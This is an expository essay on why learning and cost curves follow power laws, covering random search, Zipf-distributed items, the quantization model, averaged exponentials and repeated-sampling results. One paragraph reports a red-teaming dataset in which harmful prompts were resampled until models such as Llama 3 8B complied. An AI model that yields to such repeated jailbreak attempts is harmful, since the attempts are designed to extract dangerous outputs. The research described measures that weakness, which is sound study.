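In *Scaling laws of recovering Bernoulli*, Cho (2020) considered a learner estimating the bias of one coin and suggested that scaling laws might come from log loss itself, whatever the network or the kind of data. Cho calculated that Δ more tosses after the first N reduce the loss by Δ/N times a factor that depends on how the tosses fell. Cho was almost certain that the derivation contained a mistake, and the weak point is the assumption that Δ/N largely determines the size of the gain. If it did, the gains would add up to a logarithm of N and eventually take the loss below its floor. But the factor averages about 1/N, so the gain shrinks as Δ/N², as an excess of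 1/(2N) over the floor implies. The coin therefore produces a power law with an exponent of 1, so log loss alone cannot account for the far flatter curves of language models.

### How far the bounds reach

Jeon and Van Roy use the identity to calculate how quickly an ideal learner could improve when the source is more complicated. The simplest such source is linear regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise and the learner must find the weights. They prove upper and lower bounds on the excess loss averaged over the first T examples, and both shrink roughly as (d/2T) × ln T when T is large. The logarithm appears because the average includes the early steps, when the excess loss is high. With 100 weights, 10,000 examples and a noise variance of 1, the upper bound on the average is about 0.023 nats, while the excess loss on the last example is about 0.005 nats.

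Jeon and Van Roy prove a similar upper bound when a deep neural network with P random weights generates the data. After T examples, the bound is P/(2T), apart from a logarithmic factor. Doubling the number of weights therefore means that about twice as many examples are needed to reach the same bound, but the bound still falls roughly in proportion to 1/T. It is of little use when there are fewer examples than weights, and Jeon and Van Roy note that it cannot explain successful learning in that range.

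Infinitely many parameters need not flatten the curve either. In another of their cases, the source is a network with infinitely many hidden units, but most of the total weight falls on a few of them. A constant K sets how concentrated the weight is. With d inputs, the upper bound on average excess loss is proportional to d × K/T, ignoring logarithms. If you sample m units in proportion to their weight, you get at most about K × ln(1 + m/K) different units on average, so the number that matters grows very slowly. A source has to keep supplying new things worth learning at a faster rate than this to make the curve much flatter.

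### Sources that never run out of parameters

In *Predictability, Complexity, and Learning* (2001), William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby classified sources by that rate. They defined predictive information as the Shannon information that a sequence's past gives about its future. This excludes anything in the past that doesn't help prediction, such as the outcomes of fair coin tosses.

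They found that predictive information can behave in three ways as the length n of the observed past increases. It can stay finite, as it does for a repeating pattern once the observer has found its place in the cycle. When the observer is learning a finite number of parameters, d, it grows as (d/2) log n. For sources that no finite set of parameters can describe, it can grow as a power, n^ν, with ν between 0 and 1.

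When the examples are independent given θ and the future is long enough to reveal θ, predictive information is the same as information about θ. The identity then gives the learning curve as the slope of n^ν:

excess loss ∝ n^(ν−1), so α = 1 − ν

The learning curve is flatter when predictive information grows faster. At ν = 1, every example would add the same amount of it, and the curve would be as flat as the telephone reader's.

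Mapping the height of rough ground along a road shows how such a power can arise. Suppose a surveyor takes n noisy readings at random places, and the height varies like a random walk, so the variance of the height difference between two points is proportional to the distance between them. The surveyor divides the road into m equal stretches and averages the readings in each. Each stretch contains about n/m readings, so noise contributes a squared error proportional to m/n. Treating each stretch as level adds a squared error proportional to 1/m. Using more stretches increases the first error and reduces the second, and the two balance when m is proportional to √n.

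With 100 readings, it might be worth estimating 10 heights, and with 10,000 readings, 100 heights. The squared error then falls as n^(−1/2), whereas with a fixed number of parameters it would fall as n^(−1). Fisher information still adds up for any single height, but the readings are divided among more heights as n grows. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby found that predictive information also grows as the square root of n for learning a probability distribution with this kind of roughness.

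### Predicted and measured exponents

The table lists the theoretical exponents beside those that Hestness and colleagues measured in 2017 for the best model at each amount of data. The multiples are calculated from the exponents.

| Task and measure of error | Exponent | Multiple of the data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words, log loss | 0.0656 | about 39,000 |
| Predicting characters, log loss | 0.094 | about 1,600 |
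| Translation, share of word pieces wrong | 0.128 | about 225 |
| Speech recognition, share of characters wrong | 0.299 | about 10 |
| Image classification, share of first guesses wrong | 0.309 | about 9 |
| *Theory: typical error of an estimate* | 0.5 | 4 |
| *Theory: squared error or log loss* | 1 | 2 |

The language models used log loss, so the figure to compare them with is 1. Their measured exponents are more than ten times smaller.

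Part of the gap could come from the fitting. Hestness and colleagues fitted these curves with a formula that has no floor, so they fitted total error, which falls by a smaller percentage than the error above a floor. For word prediction, though, adding a floor cannot make an exponent of 1 fit. Their power law falls by about a third over the 400-fold increase in text. A curve with an exponent of 1 and a floor that matched the power law at both ends would drop early and then stay nearly flat. After a twentyfold increase in text, its loss would be about 69% of the starting value, against 82% on the power law. Hestness and colleagues describe smooth power laws with no such bend. A lower floor and an exponent only somewhat above 0.0656 would be much harder to rule out.

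Their closest attempt at a direct test used two translation models of fixed size, whose exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 also fell short of the theoretical 0.5. For these models they included a floor in the formula, used the same kind of error as the theory and took the median of several training runs. They could not check two of the theory's assumptions, about how the data are distributed and whether the network can represent the correct function. The test also calls for caution because the theory requires far more data than parameters. The models had 17 and 48 million parameters, and the full training set had roughly 130 million word pieces in each language, which is only about eight and three per parameter.

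Assuming an ideal learner is a further idealisation. Jeon and Van Roy prove that any other predictor's excess loss equals the ideal learner's plus a penalty for the difference between their predictions. Their earlier paper, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), divides a trained network's loss into a floor and three removable parts, which are due to the limits of what the network can represent, too little data, and imperfect use of what it has learned. Only the part due to limited data has the form of information still to be gained. A flat measured curve might therefore reflect a source that is very rich in structure or a network that fails to use much of the information in its examples.

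If the networks were close to ideal and their floors negligible, the word-prediction exponent would imply ν ≈ 0.93. Doubling the text would then multiply the total Shannon information by about 1.9, close to the factor of 2 that strict additivity would give. This makes the first assumption look odd, because the closer Shannon information is to additive, the more slowly the learner improves. Hestness and colleagues suggested that to beat the power law, models would have to extract more and more information from each additional example. But for an ideal learner, the Shannon information per example falls faster on a steeper curve.

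Averaging independent measurements would produce a different curve, so a forecaster cannot use it to justify extending one whose exponent is 0.07. Hestness and colleagues also found that changing the network's design mostly moved the curve up or down. Two quite different designs for word prediction had almost the same exponent as each other, and so did two for speech. This suggests that the exponent depends mainly on the problem and its data, though it doesn't show how.

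If the source of the data had a finite number of parameters, however large, an ideal learner's excess loss would eventually fall as 1/n, so the flat stretch of the curve would be followed by a steeper one. Total loss would still level off as it neared the floor. With a finite source, networks beyond a certain size would bring no further benefit. Jeon and Van Roy assumed an infinitely complex source in their 2022 paper because larger networks and more data had kept improving performance. The evidence cannot show whether the source is infinite or just much larger than any network so far, and forecasts far enough ahead depend on which is true.

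## Power laws from searching for improvements

Many improvements come from trying alternatives and keeping the best. An engineer tests a new production line layout, or a developer tries a new training setting, and most of these trials fail. In *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, Muth (1986) used random search within a fixed population of possible technologies to explain why factory costs follow a power law. In his model, the exponent depends on how rare very cheap methods are, so it can be much smaller than the 1/2 or 1 that comes from averaging measurements.

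### The best of n tries

Suppose a factory picks production methods at random, independently of one another, and always uses the cheapest it has found. Let F(x) be the chance that a single pick costs less than x. The best of n picks costs more than x only if every one of them does, so:

P(best of n > x) = (1 − F(x))^n

In the simplest case, a pick is equally likely to cost anything between 0 and 1, which makes F(x) equal to x. The average best cost is the area under this probability curve:

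average best cost = ∫₀¹ (1 − x)^n dx = 1/(n + 1)

On average, one pick costs 1/2, the best of nine picks costs 1/10, and the best of 99 costs 1/100. When the number of picks is large, the average cost of the best one falls as a power law with exponent 1.

If F(x) is proportional to x^k when x is small, then for large n the probability above is close to e^(−b × n × x^k), where b is a constant. Halving x and multiplying n by 2^k leaves that expression unchanged, so halving the best cost takes 2^k times as many tries. The average best cost therefore falls as n^(−1/k). Wright's 80% curve would require a k of about 3.1. The exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to training computation would require a k of 20, so halving the target cost would make each try about a million times less likely to reach it.

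Each try adds one to n whether or not it succeeds, so tries serve as the additive information. Proportional progress comes from the lower tail of the cost distribution, because x^k shrinks by the same factor each time x halves, however low x already is. This also gives a reason for the power of E in the equation dE/dn = −c × E^(1+a), which otherwise looks arbitrary. Here a equals k, and the factor E^k is the chance that the next try succeeds.

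McNerney and colleagues explain the uniform case as a competition between two exponentials. When the best cost so far is c, the next try beats it with probability c, and a success halves the cost on average. Successes therefore become rarer as the cost falls. The nth try is the best so far with probability 1/n, so the expected number of new bests in n tries is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or about ln n + 0.58. That is about 7.5 in the first thousand tries and 0.7 in the next thousand.

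This count is the same for every continuous cost distribution, provided the tries are independent. Under the same conditions, after n tries there is an even chance that the next n will bring no improvement. The cost of any one product falls in irregular steps, and the smooth power law describes the average over many searches.

### What the tail has to look like

McNerney and colleagues note that the x^k form covers any distribution with a valid power series at zero cost. Near zero, the first term of the series outweighs the rest, and its exponent determines k. But if the probability density is above zero at zero cost, k is 1 and costs halve with every doubling of tries, much faster than on most industrial curves. A flatter curve requires the density to fall to zero at a particular rate as cost approaches zero, and the theory doesn't explain why it should.

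If even the cheapest possible method costs something, the search has a floor. With costs spread evenly between 20 and 100, the best of n averages 20 + 80/(n + 1). The excess over 20 still follows a power law, but the total is already down to 20.8 after 99 tries and can hardly fall further. *Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976) treats applied research as a search within a distribution, and basic research as work that shifts the distribution or discovers a new one. A new process with costs between 10 and 90 would lower the floor and let costs fall further, but no one could predict from the old cost curve when it would arrive.

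If cost follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, the best cost found falls more slowly than any power law. The lognormal is a natural candidate because it arises when cost is the product of many independent factors. Under it, the chance that a method costs less than x shrinks faster than any power of x as x approaches zero, and the best cost after n tries falls roughly as e^(−σ√(2 ln n)), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. With σ = 1, doubling the tries cuts the median best cost by about 28% after 10 tries, 18% after 1,000 and 13% after a million. A straight log-log line drawn through the values at 10 and 100 tries and extended to a million would predict less than a quarter of the true cost.

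Muth pointed out that the theory agrees with four features of factory data: the power law itself, slower improvement at the start, irregular steps, and an eventual end to cost reduction. Other theories, Muth argued, either failed to fit the main facts or assumed what they were meant to explain. Random search is less circular, because somebody could check how common low-cost methods are without using a learning curve. But agreement with four familiar patterns doesn't measure the tail, and without that measurement k is just another name for the exponent.

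The horizontal axis is another weak point. In the theory it is the number of tries, whereas in Wright's law it is the number of aircraft built, and the two match only if each aircraft leads to the same number of tries. McNerney and colleagues list investment, installed capacity, research spending and time as other proxies for innovative effort, and say researchers seriously disagree about which is best.

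### Components that must change together

Changing one part of a product usually forces changes in others, as when a new engine needs new mountings. Auerswald, Kauffman and colleagues extended Muth's model to products with many interacting parts in 2000, and in their simulations costs sometimes appeared to follow a power law. McNerney and colleagues simplified that model enough to derive the power law and its exponent mathematically. In the simplified model, each component affects d components, counting itself. Every attempt at innovation goes as follows:

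1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for all d components that it affects.
3. Keep the new set if its total cost is lower than before, and otherwise discard it.

A set of d costs can add up to less than x only if each of them is below x. If the chance of that for one component is proportional to x^k, then for d independent draws it is proportional to x^(kd). The exponent of the learning curve is therefore:

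α = 1/(k × d)

If k = 1, each doubling of attempts halves the cost when d = 1. When d = 3, the exponent is 1/3 and each doubling cuts the cost by 21%, close to the 80% curve. The total number of components doesn't affect the exponent. As before, attempts add up while progress is proportional, but the amount of proportional progress now depends on the product's design as well as on the tail.

In real designs, changing some components affects more of the design than changing others. A component can improve when engineers change it or when they change another component that affects it. Its long-run rate of improvement depends on whichever of these changes affects the fewest components. The component for which that number is largest eventually determines the slope of the whole cost curve. In simulations of seven-component designs, McNerney and colleagues found that costs fell steadily when four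 components were equally slow to improve. When a single component was the slowest, costs stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply.

Such a bottleneck can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose that 90% of the initial cost falls with exponent 1/2 and the other 10% with exponent 1/4. Over the first sixteenfold increase in attempts, the total falls with an apparent exponent of 0.47. Extending that trend to a million attempts gives only 40% of the true cost, because by then the slower-falling part makes up most of the total.

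The evidence for the model consists of simulations, whose long-run slopes matched the formula. Engineers already use tables called design structure matrices to record which parts of a product, such as a car brake, affect which others. McNerney and colleagues proposed calculating d from these tables and checking whether technologies with more entangled designs have improved more slowly. They did not carry out the test, and they saw two obstacles: nobody has a good independent measure of k, and d changes with how finely the table divides the product. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* suggests extending a method for studying past innovations by using these matrices to predict future costs. Until somebody does the comparison, the formula explains how exponents could differ between technologies but does not predict the exponent for any particular one.

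### Searches that build on earlier finds

Muth's model and the simplified model of interacting components both assume that new designs are tried at random. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better by drawing on science and past designs. Counting how often a try sets a new record is a simple way to check the assumption, since independent tries produce so few records.

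Speedrunners, who compete to finish a computer game in the shortest time, fail this check spectacularly. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, collected 1,731 world records in 25 categories, each with at least 50 records. Setting 50 records by independent draws from a fixed distribution would take about 10^21 attempts. The runners must have been improving the distribution itself, by practising and finding better routes. Even so, the average percentage improvement shrank as a power law in the number of previous records. The power law therefore survives in a case where Muth's explanation for it cannot be right. (For machine-learning benchmarks, which had at most 14 successive best results each, Erdil and Sevilla could not tell a power-law decline from an exponential one.)

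AI agents now run searches like this. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn 2026) describes an agent that the researcher Andrej Karpathy set to work on the training code of a small language model. In two days it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster. If the starting code counts as one random draw, 700 more independent draws would beat the best so far only about six times. The agent may have found more because it learned from its earlier experiments, as Karpathy said it did. But blind search could also produce about 19 improvements if the code had four independent parts and each part got 175 of the experiments, so the count alone doesn't show that the agent learned.

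*EdgeBench* (2026), a study by ByteDance, includes a more direct test. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 for twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour runs that each started from nothing. The continuous runs reached an average score of 43.0, against 36.1 for the best of the separate runs. Keeping the work and feedback from earlier attempts therefore added 6.9 points over starting again each time.

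The study also tracked five models' best scores so far on 134 tasks. On average, the fraction of the attainable score still missing after time t closely followed:

missing fraction = 1/(1 + (t/t_mid)^β)

Here t_mid is the time at which half the attainable score is still missing. If β is 1, this is the uniform search formula with time measured in units of t_mid, and for any β it becomes a power law once t is much larger than t_mid. *EdgeBench* derives the curve from a model of cumulative learning rather than blind search. The parts of a task that an agent has already solved help it solve others, but harder parts take exponentially more effort to reach, so progress depends on the logarithm of time. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points against 0.390 for this one. One of them was the curve that *EdgeBench* associates with repeated independent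 attempts, so the continuous runs are much better evidence of cumulative learning than the shape of the curve is.

### Chunking and the power law of practice

In a chapter of *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition*, edited by Anderson (1981), Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed that human practice involves a different kind of accumulation, the learning of chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to handle as one, as a reader handles a familiar word instead of its letters. They assume that people learn chunks at a constant average rate, that dealing with a chunk takes less time than dealing with its parts separately, and that larger patterns recur less often than smaller ones.

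The task with ten lights and ten buttons shows why progress slows. Suppose a person divides the lights into equal groups and needs one step per group.

| Lights per group | Steps per trial | Patterns to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 2 | 64 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,023 |

Going from ten steps to five takes 20 new chunks, but going from two to one takes about a thousand. At a constant rate of learning, the last halving takes about fifty times as much practice as the one from ten to five.

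The steady supply of chunks corresponds to additive information. Whether progress is proportional depends on how fast the number of patterns grows with their size, and the assumption that larger patterns are rarer is not enough to determine that rate. If the number of patterns needed is proportional to size^r, and time per trial is inversely proportional to size, then time per trial falls as n^(−1/r), which is a power law. But with lights that are either on or off, the number of patterns grows roughly as 2^size. If the row of lights could be extended indefinitely, time per trial would fall only as 1/log n, which is slower than any power law.

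Rosenbloom and Newell relied on a simulation instead. Their full model needed so much computation that they completed only nine trials, using five lights. They then ran 72,633 trials of a faster approximation, in which each trial took 13 processing cycles plus 31 for every pattern used. The resulting curve was close to straight on log-log axes, like the human one. But they had to let the simulated learner form a chunk at only 1% of its opportunities, because otherwise it would have mastered the task within about four passes through the 1,023 patterns. A trial with five lights on could become less than four times faster, going from 168 cycles to 44 once a single chunk covered the pattern, and several kinds of curve can look straight over so short a range.

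Real practice is also less smooth than the simulation. Novikov recounts that Bryan and Harter, who studied telegraph operators in 1899, found plateaus where performance stopped improving while the operators moved from letters to words and from words to phrases. This supports the idea that people learn chunks, but not that learning them improves performance steadily. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) tracked one person's times on a simple assembly task and found that the power law was only a first approximation. One slump came from a mismatch between the person's level of skill and the surroundings, which a theory based on learning chunks at a steady rate would not predict.

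Novikov thinks the shape of a learning curve mainly reflects how often different situations occur. He criticizes a century of attempts to infer a learner's inner workings from that shape, and he counts the chunking theory among them. The criticism applies less to chunking than he suggests, because the theory's third assumption is about the task rather than the learner. A person who forms chunks at the same rate will improve along a steeper curve if the task's large patterns come up more often.

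## Power laws made from many exponential curves

Novikov's learner masters each situation after one encounter. When all situations are equally common, its error falls exponentially. When a few are common and a great many are rare, it masters them at very different times, and its total error, the sum of many exponential curves, can fall as a power law. Exponential curves can also combine into a power law when people learn at different speeds or when problems differ in difficulty.

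### Adding up the parts

Divide the excess error into parts, and suppose that each unit of experience removes a fixed fraction of whatever remains of a part. If part k starts at c_k and shrinks at the rate r_k, the total is:

E(n) = Σ c_k × e^(−r_k × n)

Σ means the sum over all the parts. The table has six parts. Each is ten times slower than the one above it and starts with 1/√10 (about a third) as much error.

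| Rate r | Error at the start | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 36.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 31.6 | 28.6 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.001 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.00001 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 146 | 79.8 | 25.1 | 7.8 | 2.4 |
| Power law 80/√n | | 80 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.5 |

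The sum of the six parts stays within about 11% of a power law between n = 1 and n = 1,000, although none of the parts is close to a power law by itself.

At n = 100, the parts with rates well above 1/100 have almost gone, and those with rates well below it have hardly changed. The remaining error is therefore roughly the starting error of the parts slower than 1/n. If all the parts slower than any given rate r start with a combined error of C × r^α, the sum comes to:

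E(n) = C × Γ(1+α) × n^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which here only adds a constant factor between about 0.89 and 1 when α is below 1. A power law therefore needs a heavy tail of slow parts, and a small exponent means much of the error is in very slow parts.

Proportional progress holds only for the total, not for any single part. Improvement in the total slows because the quick parts finish first, even if the learner and the remaining parts haven't changed.

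### Common and rare situations

Models with a fixed number of parameters give exponents of 1/2 or 1, and Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, looked for the simplest model that could give smaller ones. Hutter's learner keeps a list of every item it has seen and the correct label for each. If an item is on the list, the learner gives the stored label. If not, it makes an error and adds the item. When item k turns up with probability p_k, the chance that it is still missing after n examples is (1 − p_k)^n, so the expected error is:

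E(n) = Σ p_k × (1 − p_k)^n ≈ Σ p_k × e^(−p_k × n)

This is the general sum with c_k and r_k both equal to p_k. A rare item is slow to learn, but it also matters little when the learner is tested.

The shape now depends on the frequencies. Rank the items from the most common to the least, and suppose that they follow a Zipf distribution, in which frequency is a power of rank:

p_k = ζ × k^(−(1+β))

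The constant ζ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β must be above zero. The exponent of the learning curve follows in three steps:

1. After n examples, the learner has probably met the items with p_k above 1/n. Those are the items up to rank K = (ζ × n)^(1/(1+β)).
2. The items beyond rank K have a combined probability of about (ζ/β) × K^(−β).
3. Putting the first expression into the second makes the error proportional to n^(−β/(1+β)).

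The learning curve is therefore a power law with exponent α = β/(1+β). Hutter and Novikov both replace the sum by an integral, which gives the same exponent and also the height of the curve:

E(n) ≈ ζ^(1/(1+β)) × Γ(β/(1+β)) / (1+β) × n^(−β/(1+β))

For β = 1, frequencies fall as 1/k², ζ is about 0.61 and the error is about 0.69 × n^(−1/2). For β = 0.5, they fall as 1/k^1.5, ζ is about 0.38 and the error is about 0.94 × n^(−1/3).

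| Examples n | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | 100 equally common items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9% | 20% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 9.4% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 4.4% | practically zero |
| To halve the error | 4 times as many | 8 times as many | 69 more |

When all parts are equally frequent, they have the same rate, so their sum is a single exponential, here e^(−n/100). The learner is the same in all three columns.

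A small exponent requires an extremely heavy tail. To match the exponent of 0.0656 that Hestness and colleagues measured for word prediction, β would have to be about 0.07. Items ranked below the first million would then make up 36% of everything the learner encounters.

The model also shows how the supply of things to learn could be endless. Its error is the chance that the next example is new, so the number of different items seen grows as n^(1/(1+β)). If the learner has to learn each label separately, its Shannon information grows at the same rate. This is the power-law growth, n^ν, in Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby's classification of sources, with ν = 1/(1+β). Their rule α = 1 − ν therefore gives β/(1+β) again.

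Hutter also tried other distributions. If frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error still follows a power law, but with an exponent of 1. If they fall even faster, the error keeps returning to at least the order of 1/n, as long as the number of possible items is infinite. With a finite number of items, the power law must eventually end. Hutter found power laws to be universal in this weak sense, though most of them are too steep to match neural networks.

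The exponential curve for equally common items is much more fragile. When labels contain random mistakes, the learner has to average several examples of each item, which adds a term of order 1/n to the squared error. This term hides the exponential but not the Zipf power law, which falls more slowly than 1/n. Plotting the average error over all the examples so far, as Wright did with the cost of aircraft, can also hide the exponential. With m equally common items, this average approaches m/n, a power law with exponent 1, even though the error on the next example falls exponentially. With Zipf frequencies, both plots have the same exponent.

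A learner that only memorises differs greatly from a neural network, which can often handle an item it has never seen. Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as an account of deep learning but believes that it captures a true reason for the scaling laws. Novikov accepts a similar limit on his own model, in which mastering one situation neither helps nor hinders mastering another. He also reports that research on debugging, assembly and repair work arrived separately at the formula β/(1+β), and he takes this agreement as confirmation that the regularity is general. That conclusion seems too strong, because two derivations that start from the same sum and the same Zipf frequencies must reach the same exponent, whether or not either kind of work has such frequencies.

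### Skills in place of items

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply the idea to skills, which can carry over to new examples. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete chunks, which they call quanta, and that the network learns them in order of how often they are useful. One quantum might be the ability to close an open bracket, even in a sentence the network has never seen. If the frequencies of use follow a power law, the loss should too. They checked this prediction on toy datasets and, tentatively, on language models.

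This model, unlike Hutter's, covers network size. If a network has unlimited data but room for only K quanta, its loss comes from the quanta beyond rank K and falls as K^(−β). If K is proportional to the number of parameters, the exponent for model size is also β. The exponent for data is only β/(1+β), because each further quantum is rarer and takes more examples to encounter. With β = 0.5, doubling the parameters removes 29% of the excess loss and doubling the data removes 21%.

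*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) builds a combined formula on this argument. The number of skills a network learns depends on both its capacity and the amount of unrepeated text, so the benefit of a larger network depends on how much unrepeated text is available for training.

Since β is never negative, the exponent for model size should always be larger than the exponent for text. Kaplan and colleagues found the reverse, 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for text, but the comparison is uncertain because their formula has no floor. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model also usually predicts too small an exponent for training steps. That model assumes that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the skill's frequency. In the paper's alternative, the Domino model, the exponents for steps and model size are equal, as they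 would be if the number of skills learned grew in proportion to the number of steps. Neither model works when frequencies fall exactly as 1/k, because both then predict an exponent of zero for model size.

### Fast and slow learners

In psychology, averaging many people's exponential learning curves can produce what looks like a power law. In 1981 Newell and Rosenbloom averaged results across participants in each of 15 experiments, and Evans and colleagues report that the power law fitted better than the exponential in all 15. In *The Power Law Repealed*, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort (2000) instead fitted each person and experimental condition separately. According to *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, their data covered 475 people in 24 skill-learning experiments, and the exponential fitted better in more than 80% of individual cases.

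Both results can be right, because averaging can turn exponentials into a power law. Suppose that each person's error is e^(−μn) and that the rates μ vary between people according to a gamma distribution. This is a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, with density proportional to μ^(a−1) × e^(−μ/b). A small a makes the rates very uneven, and b sets their scale. To find the average error, multiply the density by e^(−μn) and integrate over μ. The multiplication only changes the 1/b in the exponent to 1/b + n, so the integral is a standard one, and the result is:

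average error = (1 + b × n)^(−a)

This is the formula derived from additive information and proportional progress, with a replacing α and 1/b replacing n₀. In that derivation n₀ measured the learner's prior experience, but here learners start with no knowledge, and the bend in the curve comes from the scale of the learning rates.

*Power laws of learning and forgetting* (Murre and Chessa, 2011) proves that no other distribution of rates gives exactly this curve, but other distributions soon come close to a power law. If the rates are spread evenly between zero and b, the average error approaches 1/(bn). It also falls as 1/n if the rates follow the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. In the long run, the average error depends only on the slowest learners. In both distributions, the share of people with rates below r is proportional to r when r is small, so α equals 1. If nobody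 learns more slowly than some minimum rate above zero, the average error eventually falls exponentially.

Murre and Chessa simulated experiments with 20 learning trials, no noise, and learning rates drawn from a gamma distribution with a = b = 1. Every individual curve was exponential, but the power law fitted the average better than the exponential as soon as there were more than a few participants. For larger groups, the exponential fitted better only when the participants' learning rates were nearly equal.

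*On the time course of short-term forgetting* shows the same effect in data from an experiment on the sense of balance. When the researchers fitted curves to each person's data separately, the power law's typical error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's. The difference was negligible when they fitted a single curve to all 921 data points together.

A more flexible formula can fit better without being closer to the truth, so Evans and colleagues reanalyzed 17 of Heathcote's data sets with a method that accounts for flexibility. They also tried versions of both curves in which learning starts slowly and then speeds up. An exponential curve did best in 15 of the 17 data sets, and in 11 of those it was the version with the slow start. The power law with a slow start did best in the other two, both on mental arithmetic, and the ordinary power law did best in none. For one person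 learning a sequence of key presses, the fitted power law implied a median time of 0.11 seconds after very long practice, which Evans and colleagues consider implausibly fast. The exponential implied 1.71 seconds.

These results are strong evidence against a power law for individual practice on laboratory tasks. They are weaker evidence about what happens inside a learner, since a person's own curve can also be an average. Murre and Chessa point out that if a student learns the words in a vocabulary list at different rates, the student's score on the whole list can follow a power law. In *Human learning*, Newell, Mayer-Kress and Liu make a similar proposal about processes within one person that improve on different time scales. (This is Karl Newell, not the Newell of the chunking theory.) They suspect that the power law is a special and perhaps idealised case.

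Differences between people are unlikely to explain the flattest curves. To match the exponent of the 80% aircraft curve, a would have to be 0.32, and about 37% of learners would then learn at less than a tenth of the average rate. With an exponent of 0.05, almost 80% would learn that slowly. People learning the same task are unlikely to vary that much, but the parts of a large task might.

An average curve can also mislead when different students contribute to different parts of it. *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, a study of Chinese classrooms, found that correct answers rose from 65.6% on a student's first practice of a pitch to 72.7% on the thirtieth. Only 11.8% of the practice records reached the thirtieth practice. Some of the late rise could therefore have come from weaker students dropping out, and the researchers recalculated the curve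 using only the records that went that far.

Whether averaging is a problem depends on what the curve is for. Psychologists wanted a law for one person, and the averaged curve followed a different law. A developer who forecasts a language model's loss wants the average over all the text, so a power law that exists only in the average is still the right thing to forecast. But its exponent may change if the mixture of texts changes.

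### Easy and hard problems

A power law can even appear when nothing is learning. Give a language model the same problem many times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n, which is exponential in n. But researchers who averaged over whole sets of problems found power laws. (They plotted the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is almost equal to the failure rate once failures are rare.)

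Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed two existing datasets in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* In one, Pythia, a family of small open language models, made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. The other recorded repeated attempts to get models such as Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to answer 159 harmful prompts. On each individual problem or prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts, and the power law came from the spread of difficulty across them.

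They prove that the average failure rate follows a power law in the number of attempts, with exponent b, if the density of problems with single-attempt success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. Under mild conditions, only this spread produces that power law. The share of problems with a success rate below p is then proportional to p^b. With b = 0.3, about half of the problems that the model solves less than once in a thousand attempts have a success rate below one in ten thousand. Ten times as many attempts would then halve the failure rate.

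If success rates on different problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after n attempts is 1/(n + 1). Muth's search model gives the same formula for the expected lowest cost after n draws, when costs are spread evenly over the same range.

One model, Meta's small Llama 3 8B, broke the pattern in the way the theorem predicts. Every harmful prompt worked on it within the number of attempts allowed. It therefore had no tail of nearly impossible prompts, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

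The theorem suggests another way to forecast. The usual method fits a straight line to the average on log-log axes. Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of single-attempt success rates and use it to calculate the average for any number of attempts. However, many hard problems show no successes, and 1,000 attempts per problem are usually too few to distinguish a success rate of 1 in 5,000 from one of 1 in 50,000. Their method counts these problems as one group with rates somewhere below 1 in 1,000, rather than guessing a rate for each, and fits a smooth distribution to that group and the measured rates together.

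On the full data, the two methods gave similar exponents. On artificial data, where the true exponent was known, the new method's relative error was about ten times smaller. Equivalently, it needed between a hundred and ten thousand times less computation for the same accuracy. But Schaeffer and colleagues generated the artificial problems from distributions with the required power-law tail, so the test shows how well the method measures such a tail but not how well it detects that one is missing. A few problems that the model can never solve would create a floor, and no number of failed attempts could distinguish them from very hard problems with certainty.

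Nobody yet knows why real benchmarks have such tails. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that designers choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a neat power law. Neither reason guarantees that the next benchmark will show the same pattern.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Novikov adds a version for training steps. On a bowl-shaped error surface, each step removes a fixed fraction of the error in each direction, and the fraction is larger in steeper directions. The total error is again a sum of exponentials, and the curvatures of the bowl determine their rates. If the curvatures fall with rank as i^(−(1+β)) and the starting error in each direction is proportional to its curvature, the power-law exponent is β/(1+β), the same as for Zipf frequencies. If the starting error is spread over the curvatures as a gamma distribution,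 the curve is the one Murre and Chessa found for groups of people.

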